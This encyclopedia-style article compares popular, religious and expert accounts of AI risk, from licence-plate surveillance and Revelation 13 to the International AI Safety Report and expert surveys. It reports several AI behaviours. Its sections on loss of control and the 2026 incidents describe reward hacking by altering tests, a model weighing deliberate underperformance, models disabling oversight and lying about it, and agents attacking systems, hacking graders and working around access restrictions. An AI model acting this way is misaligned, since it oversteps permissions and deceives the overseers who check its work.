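# AI as surveillance, demon or technical hazard: popular, religious and expert accounts of AI risk

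## Framing, conspiracy theories and the Christian end-times story

Accounts of AI risk explain how artificial intelligence (AI) might do harm and what people should do about it. AI researchers and official bodies usually write about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for a bad end, and about systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Many other people come to the subject through fear of surveillance, biblical prophecy or stories of a hidden plan. These accounts overlap, and one person can hold several. Most of the research on the popular and religious accounts is American, and its findings may not apply in countries with different churches and police forces.

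### One camera in several accounts

An automated license plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs passing vehicles. The American company Flock Safety supplies one of the most widely used systems. According to AP's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026), the cameras record each vehicle's plate and other characteristics, and law enforcement agencies can search and share the data. Police call the network an invaluable crime-fighting tool, while some critics call it unconstitutional mass surveillance.

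The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is among those critics. Its campaign page, *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, stresses that a record of car journeys reveals which doctor a driver sees and which house of worship and protests the driver attends. In this account, companies and police officers cause the harm, and ordinary politics can stop it. Residents can press the city council to cancel the camera contract, and legislatures can regulate or ban the cameras.

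*Global Surveillance and Behavioral Prediction is Here* (End Times Unlocked, July 2026) is a letter announcing a video by Jimmy Evans, the American preacher who founded Tipping Point Ministries. Evans lists sensors, biometric identification and AI that can process everything at once. He argues that these make possible, for the first time, the world ruler he finds in chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible. He adds that AI is not the Antichrist, who he believes is a man with Satan's power who still needs tools. He does not call for legislation, but asks readers to share the video and give money because, he says, Jesus is coming soon and people who do not know him are running out of time.

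AI safety researchers discuss surveillance as a way to entrench political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists it among the mechanisms of "lock-in", by which people in power can make their views permanent. AI already helps run video surveillance, and as it improves, an authoritarian government could use it to search vast amounts of data, identify dissenters and tighten its control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains why this might be worse than past repression. Abolishing slavery and winning the vote for women both required people to shift existing power structures, and rulers with perfect surveillance and automated enforcement might have prevented either.

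Religion alone does not determine how a person interprets the cameras. The Christian writer Elizabeth Prata lives in Georgia, where Flock cameras are common. In *Fearing the Flock?*, she accepts that officials have misused the data but does not invoke the Antichrist. She treats the cameras and their misuse as evidence of human sin, and tells readers to think about God, who knows everything about them and never misuses that knowledge.

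### What a frame does

Communication researchers call this kind of selection framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgment and suggest remedies, though a given text may perform only some of these functions. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which picked out civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

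What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain program was chosen by 72%. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain program when it was described this way, although the expected number of deaths is 400 for every option.

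However, a frame in a text does not always affect the reader. Entman argues that salience also depends on the reader's "schemata", the clusters of ideas already in their mind. Someone who has expected a world ruler since childhood may connect even a passing mention of a camera with that ruler, while a reader without that expectation may not notice the mention.

His four functions lead to questions that anyone can ask of an account of AI risk:

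- Who or what causes the harm, and who deserves the blame?
- By what mechanism does the harm come about?
- On what evidence does the account rest?
- What remedy follows?

The question about evidence is an addition to Entman's scheme. It is needed because a frame can be complete and persuasive and still be false. For the camera, the answers look like this:

| | ACLU | End Times Unlocked | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
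|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Camera companies and police | A future world ruler with Satan's power | Authoritarian governments |
| Mechanism | A searchable national record of car journeys | Sensors, biometrics and AI let one man monitor the world | AI sifts mass data to find dissenters |
| Evidence | Reported cases of misuse and error | A match between Revelation 13 and current technology | Existing AI surveillance, and a forecast of where it leads |
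| Remedy | Cancel contracts, regulate or ban the cameras | Faith in Christ before he returns | By implication, keep power from concentrating beyond recall |

The accounts agree on much of what the technology can do, but they rely on very different kinds of evidence. A reader can check the ACLU's claim that police held a mother and her children at gunpoint after cameras wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Evans claims that in one country a single dissenting comment can freeze a transaction or cancel a train ticket, but his letter names neither the country nor a source. The forecast of permanent rule is a reasoned extrapolation that nobody can yet test.

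### Conspiracy theories and documented secret programs

Surveillance is often secret, so people who fear it often suspect a plot. Whether to call the suspicion a conspiracy theory depends partly on the definition. *Conspiracy Theories*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a neutral definition, a theory in which a conspiracy among a group of agents is a central ingredient. Most philosophers who write on the subject prefer a similar definition. It covers true accounts as well as false ones, so it includes the standard histories of Watergate and of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, which *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* treats as a classic conspiracy. Taken strictly, it also covers the explanation of a surprise party.

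Psychologists tend to add further conditions to the definition of conspiracy theories. *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) describes them as allegations that two or more actors have secretly coordinated to achieve an outcome, in a matter of public interest that is not widely known. It adds that they are oppositional, describe malevolent or forbidden acts, and are "epistemically risky", or liable to be wrong. In everyday speech, the term has a narrower sense. It means an explanation of an event by a powerful group's secret plan, which people believe without adequate evidence or against the evidence. The narrower sense is more useful for AI because it separates unsupported stories from secret programs that did exist.

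They differ in the evidence behind them. COINTELPRO, the FBI program that spied on and disrupted American political groups between 1956 and 1971, was secret, organized and harmful. It is now established history because burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971 and a Senate committee later investigated the program and published its findings. In a smaller example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches of Flock's camera network and found hundreds related to political demonstrations. The claim that police used the network to look into protests therefore rests on the agencies' own logs. A claim that a hidden group put up the cameras to prepare a world government would need evidence of that group and its plan, which the search logs don't provide.

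True allegations of conspiracy may begin with little proof, so the boundary between them and unfounded theories can move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several tests that philosophers have proposed for such cases. Steve Clarke asks whether a theory makes new predictions that turn out correct, as the Watergate theory did for the journalists who pursued it, or whether its defenders keep changing it to explain away contrary facts. Brian Keeley grants that good conspirators leave little evidence, but would consider a theory less credible when diligent searches fail where similar searches have succeeded. Charles Pigden objects to the general suspicion of conspiracy theories because historians accept that many conspiracies happened. All three could agree that a claim about AI surveillance should be judged on its own evidence.

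Karl Popper, who introduced conspiracy theories as a topic in philosophy, criticized them on the grounds that conspiracies are real but seldom succeed. He wanted social science to explain the consequences that nobody intended. This matters for AI because much of what AI researchers fear is accidental, and an account built around a plotter has trouble explaining accidents.

Prophecy also differs from conspiracy theory, though the two combine easily. In Evans's account, the evil purpose comes from Satan and the future ruler, so no secret committee is necessary and the engineers who build sensors need not know what they are preparing.

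### Revelation 13 and the Antichrist

That account draws on *Revelation 13*, which Bible Hub prints in the New Revised Standard Version. The author, John, sees a beast with ten horns and seven heads rise from the sea. A dragon, which the previous chapter identifies as Satan, gives the beast power. One of the beast's heads has recovered from what seemed a mortal wound, and the whole earth follows the beast in amazement. It blasphemes against God, holds authority for forty-two months, makes war on the saints and rules "every tribe and people and language and nation".

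A second beast then rises from the earth, with horns like a lamb's and a voice like a dragon's. It brings fire down from heaven, deceives people with such signs and has them make an image of the first beast. It gives the image breath, so that the image can speak and have those who refuse to worship it killed. It also makes everyone, rich and poor, free and slave, take a mark on the right hand or the forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without this mark, which is the beast's name or the number of its name. The number is 666, although some ancient manuscripts have 616.

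Modern readers most easily connect the speaking image and the system that controls all trade with technology, and Christians have identified the mark with a series of inventions. The chapter does not describe surveillance. Evans writes of a ruler who watches every person, but he infers this from the ban on trade, since a ruler would presumably have to find every unmarked person to enforce it.

Working Preacher's *Preaching Series on Revelation (4 of 5)* (2021) notes that many people call Revelation's beast from the sea the "Antichrist", but that the word occurs only in the letters 1 John and 2 John. There it refers to deceivers who deny Christ, and according to 1 John many antichrists have already come. The familiar figure of a single ruler comes from combining these letters with the beast of Revelation and the "man of lawlessness" in 2 Thessalonians 2, the passage that Evans cites. In Christian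 tradition the Antichrist is the deceiver who opposes Christ, and in many end-times readings he is also a head of government.

### Prediction, Rome or symbol

*The Beast from the Earth (13:11-18)*, in the IVP New Testament Commentary Series, observes that readers can follow what John says and still wonder what he is referring to, whether the events he describes will literally happen and, if so, where.

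Futurist readers expect the prophecy to be fulfilled in a time still to come. The most influential version of this view in American popular culture is dispensational premillennialism. "Premillennialism" means that Christ will return before the thousand-year reign on earth described in Revelation 20. "Dispensational" means that history is divided into periods in which God deals with humanity in different ways. The preacher John Nelson Darby developed the scheme in Britain and Ireland in the 1830s, the Scofield Reference Bible spread it in America from 1909, and the *Left Behind* novels brought it to a mass readership in the 1990s. In its usual form, Christ first takes believers up from the earth in the "rapture". Seven years of tribulation follow, during which the Antichrist rules. Christ then returns, defeats him and begins the thousand years. On this reading, a new payment system or camera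 network can be a sign that the time is near because it prepares for the prophecy's fulfillment, even if it does not itself fulfill it.

Other scholars place the chapter in the first-century Roman Empire. John addressed his book to seven churches in a Roman province where cities built temples to the emperors, and he wrote of things that must happen soon. He invited his readers to calculate the beast's number, which suggests that they could. Hebrew letters double as numerals, and those in "Neron Caesar" (50, 200, 6, 50, 100, 60 and 200) add up to 666. Without the final "n" of "Neron", as in the Latin form of the name, the sum is 616, the other number in the manuscripts. Many scholars date the book to the 90s, well after Nero's death in 68, but rumors that he would return were circulating, and they would suit a beast that recovers from a mortal wound.

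In a symbolic reading of Revelation, the beasts stand for political power that demands worship, and for the propaganda that serves it, in any time or place. A preacher who reads them this way can use Revelation's language to criticize a government or a technology company without predicting anything.

Futurists who reject the Roman reading reasonably point out that no emperor ruled every nation or put a mark on every trader. Their opponents can answer that the text exaggerates, as apocalyptic writing often does. The futurists' greater difficulty is their record of failed identifications. The philosopher Lee Basham, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions the theory that Hitler was the Antichrist and remarks that Hitler is dead and the kingdom of God is nowhere near. When an identification fails, believers can keep the general expectation and apply it to the next ruler or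 machine. That makes the expectation very hard to test, and it makes a resemblance between Revelation 13 and an AI system weak evidence about what the system will do.

### End-times belief in the United States

In Christian belief, the end times are the last period of history before God's final judgment. Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults*, published in December 2022, reports a survey of 10,156 U.S. adults conducted from April 11 to 17 of that year. It found that 39% believed "we are living in the end times" and 58% did not. Among Christians, 47% believed this and 49% did not. Belief was most common among Protestants in the historically Black (76%) and evangelical (63%) traditions, and much less common among Catholics (27%) and people with no religious affiliation (23%).

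Pew conducted the survey for a study of religion and the environment, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not ask about AI. The 39% therefore measures how many people already had the end times in mind as a possible frame, not how many apply it to AI.

Most of these believers did not have a near date in mind either. Only 10% of all adults told Pew Research Center that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Asked separately what will come before that return, 20% of all adults and 44% of evangelicals chose the broadly premillennial answer, that Jesus will return after worldwide conditions worsen to a low point. This belief is looser than the dispensational scheme, which includes a rapture and a seven-year tribulation. Pastors may be more willing than their congregations to read the news as prophecy. The Baptist Paper's *Study shows 2 in 5 Americans agree*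 cites a 2020 Lifeway Research survey in which 9 in 10 pastors at evangelical and historically Black churches saw at least some current events as matching the signs Jesus gave.

More recent research connects such beliefs with attitudes to risk. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom expected the world to end within their lifetime. The survey also covered whom people held responsible for the end and five kinds of global risk, including technological risk. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater danger and supported more extreme action against it. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures. These are correlations, and a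 third factor, such as general trust in government, could explain some of them. But they fit Entman's scheme, in which a frame includes both the diagnosis of a cause and the choice of a remedy.

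## How experts describe AI risk and where they disagree

The broadest official account of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It covers general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as chatbots that can perform many kinds of task. It makes no policy recommendations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of 2026.

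### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by how the harm comes about. One category is misuse, which includes fraud. Scammers clone the voice of an executive or a family member and ask the victim for money. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Individual cases are well documented, but nobody has good figures on how common the fraud is, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it.

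A malfunction is a failure that nobody intended. For example, lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that an AI system made up. Loss of control, the scenario behind most talk of human extinction, is also a malfunction, because the system behaves in ways its developers and users did not want. Made-up citations have already caused trouble in court, whereas concern about loss of control is based on laboratory studies, theory and forecasts.

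Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and can arise even when each system works as intended. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI three months after AI support was introduced. Systemic risks also include effects on employment. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, but several others found that job prospects had worsened for young workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022.

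The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has no separate section on surveillance or the concentration of power. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left privacy to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. The 2025 edition listed privacy and market concentration among the systemic risks, but added that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI. That finding does not extend to specialized systems such as license plate readers. An earlier draft, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), went further and warned that a few companies or governments could use AI as a tool of persuasion and control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists greater monitoring of individuals by governments or corporations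 among 50 sources of risk.

Surveillance could count as either misuse or a systemic risk in the 2026 scheme. A government that used AI to hunt for dissenters would be misusing it, while a gradual loss of privacy as thousands of towns each bought cameras for ordinary police work would look more like a systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that their survey is not exhaustive, so the lack of a section on surveillance does not mean that experts consider it harmless.

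### How people could lose control of an AI system

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry decades ago. Most current versions of it begin with an ordinary difficulty in training AI systems.

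Developers improve an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score has to be something a computer or a human rater can measure. Their real goal, such as software that works for its customers, is much harder to measure, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. For software, one proxy is whether the code passes a set of tests.

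Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run programs on its own, to repair faulty software. One program adds the wrong sales tax to invoices. A test checks whether a $100 invoice, taxed at 8%, comes to $108. The agent receives 1 point if the test passes and 0 if it fails. It can earn the point by repairing the calculation or by replacing the $108 in the test with whatever total the faulty program produces.

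Suppose further that honest repairs succeed on 60% of the training tasks, while altering the test always succeeds. The average reward is then 0.6 for repairing and 1 for altering. Once the agent has found the second method, each round of training makes it more likely to use that method again. Training favors behavior that maximizes the expected value of a proxy R, while the developers care about a true goal U. R and U may rise together for a long time, but altering the test raises R to its maximum without raising U, since the customers still get wrong invoices.

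Researchers call such a shortcut reward hacking. It also occurs when people do the scoring. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score measures the right thing. In one game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead.

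These failures matter more as systems become more capable and more independent. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find behavior that the scoring rewards by mistake. They can also work for longer without help. The length of the software tasks that agents could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The company in the example might eventually put its agent in charge of a live payment system, where alarms reveal faults as tests did in training. An agent with a habit of making checks pass by any means might silence an alarm and leave the fault in place. The damage would depend on how important the system is, how much access the agent has to the internet and other tools, and what the company permits it to do without asking.

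Human oversight can miss the failure because the overseers often look at the same proxy. A manager who sees that every test has passed has little reason to read the code. Oversight is also harder with more capable models because they can increasingly tell an evaluation from real use. In one evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, its written reasoning included the possibility of deliberately performing badly in order to be deployed. In a laboratory study where researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Training against such behavior has reduced but not eliminated it, and can instead lead to outputs that get past a monitor.

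Altering a test is far less serious than a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues say requires three conditions: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The evidence available to them in late 2025 indicated that AI systems lacked these capabilities. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. Developers can also block many shortcuts. Locking the test files would prevent the one in the example, but not shortcuts that nobody had anticipated.

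None of these steps requires the coding agent to be conscious, bear malice, want power or understand what an invoice is. Bengio and colleagues define "deception" as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they do not assume that AI systems have experiences. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, but Bengio and colleagues describe accidental misalignment as the more common concern. In this account, the danger comes only from a difference between what people measured and what they meant, rather than from Satan, as in Evans's prophecy, or from plotters, as in a conspiracy theory.

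### Unintended actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance, which is the same kind of shortcut as altering a test, but attempted against real computer systems. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

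Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes four cases in which its own Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected, so human error explains part of what happened. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of this larger search, so the result depends partly on how well one of the company's models can detect misconduct by others.

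Less serious cases followed on October 9, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company grouped them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
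- Claude used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

A summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, adds that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during harmless work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thought clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its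 security and monitoring.

One would expect a model to persist if its training had rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than respecting restrictions. The cases cannot establish that cause, since vague instructions could produce some of the same behavior. They also fall far short of loss of control. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and was able to cut the connection, and none of the four kinds of action requires a long-term plan or an attempt to gain power. The cases also do not show how often a model behaves this way. Outsiders would find it hard to check Anthropic's judgment of severity because it left out the organizations' names and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

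### The warnings of September 2026

By October, the argument about losing control of AI had reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

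Resignations of this kind had happened before, but this time people who still worked at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

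The story spread quickly, and the New Indian Express ran a report by the news agency AFP under the headline *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), which left out Hubinger's probability. That probability is a personal judgment, not based on any calculation or record of past cases, but it was not unusual among specialists. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control.

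In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack alarmed him. He feared that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

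Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, rather than stop training models. His plan starts with outside evaluators. Each leading company would give them the same access as an employee, so that they could report incidents and check that the company kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of that time. In January 2026 he had complained that some earlier warnings used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

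*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament wanted an international ban on developing superintelligence, according to *AI takeover*, an article in the Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now that asked scientists what believers should make of the debate. The scientists' doubts were mostly secular. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the organization Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that began urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. The research scientist John Wyatt thought that talk of extinction was overblown, but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.

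In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His main question was whether an industry should be allowed to police itself. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason for outsiders to verify what they report, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because Coxon gave a similar warning as he left the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice.

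### Takeover, normal technology and present harms

Some researchers outside the companies' leadership have given similar warnings for years. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argues that AI systems could take over. In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, he reasons that, as in the coding example, training rewards systems for what people can measure instead of what they want, and that some systems might learn to seek influence because it helps them score well.

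The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform society because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as auditing and monitoring. They favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. Contributors to the official account disagree too, since Bengio and colleagues list Kapoor among their writers and Narayanan among their senior advisers.

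The incidents of 2026 weaken this position somewhat. According to Nolan, the models that took unsanctioned actions were still in internal testing at the companies. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against a system that causes damage before it is sold. However, the companies discovered the incidents and the harm was limited, as one would expect if ordinary monitoring and repair are adequate.

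Other critics argue that a focus on existential risk diverts attention from more imminent problems such as lost jobs and misinformation, an objection that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) summarize in *Why They Disagree*. When prominent figures called for a pause in AI development in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms were already present and came from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. One present harm is the generation of intimate images of people without their consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said this had happened to them.

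The objection is strongest as a claim about limited attention and money. It does not show that the larger danger is unreal, and some remedies, such as outside testing and incident reporting, would help with both.

Other writers connect present harms to a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two such accounts. In one, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society can no longer recover. In the other, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions stop serving human interests. Neither account requires a machine to seize power suddenly. Jedlička objects that both show society sliding toward disaster with hardly any resistance, although people have often organized against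 technologies they feared. Residents are doing so now when they press their city councils to cancel contracts for license plate cameras. Resistance may fail, but a forecast that omits it is likely to overstate how smooth the decline would be.

### Why experts differ

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why these estimates differ. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with training or publications in the field, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly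 agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with five of the statements, followed by the average rating in each group. The survey defined "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
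| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that others exaggerated the risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Many experts did not fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks overstated,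 at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read the safety literature.

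The sample is another reason for caution. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, at most ten people, so a few more answers could change their averages a good deal. Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The survey also predates the acceleration that Amodei describes, so fewer experts might now call AGI too distant to worry about. Pew Research Center has compared experts with other people in the United States, which Field did not set out to do.

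Koçak and colleagues studied arguments instead of ratings. In work first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they used several large language models to analyze interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American program whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

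The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was 37% for arguments about employment and 26% for those about AI and human relationships, so opponents contradicted each other much more often on existential risk.

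The experts seldom disagreed about current facts. On existential risk they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, whereas values and definitions mattered much more in the debate over AI companions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects defenses to develop alongside attacks, with personal AI assistants blocking other systems' attempts at persuasion much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a century or more, and that there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

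Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues also did not try to judge which premises were true. Still, they note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts talked for months and reached little agreement, also traced the dispute more to forecasts and causes than to morals.

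A single event can support either side of a dispute about forecasts or causes, even though evidence should in principle help resolve such disputes. The Hugging Face attack supports both Yampolskiy's expectation that systems will act in ways their developers did not foresee and LeCun's belief that people can contain such failures and learn from them. It cannot show whether people could still do so with a much more capable system.

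## What surveys show the public fears about AI

AI experts disagree most about the risk of human extinction. Many Americans fear extinction too, but when pollsters ask about AI's likely effects one by one, respondents are most pessimistic about privacy.

### Privacy and personal information

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the fullest list of effects people expect from AI. It reports on two surveys by the center, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania. The first surveyed 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and the second surveyed 1,320 adults, nearly all of them the same people, from June 16 to July 19. The center asked what type of impact AI would have on each of 13 areas over the next 10 years. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" answers and leaves out people who expected equal good and harm or were not sure.

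| Area | Survey | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | June–July | 6% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | June–July | 11% | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | June–July | 12% | 58% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | June–July | 12% | 51% |
| Environmental protection and sustainability | June–July | 15% | 48% |
| Mental health and well-being | Feb.–March | 17% | 48% |
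| The creative arts | Feb.–March | 22% | 43% |
| U.S. competition with China | Feb.–March | 5% | 43% |
| Education and skill development | June–July | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | Feb.–March | 19% | 38% |
| Household utility costs | Feb.–March | 14% | 38% |
| Effectiveness of government services | Feb.–March | 24% | 31% |
| Medical research and discoveries | Feb.–March | 57% | 16% |

Annenberg warns against reading the table as a single ranking because the areas come from different surveys. Privacy's place at the top is still fairly secure. It leads every area from the earlier survey by more than 20 points, and expectations of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed between the two surveys, although opposition to local data centers rose sharply.

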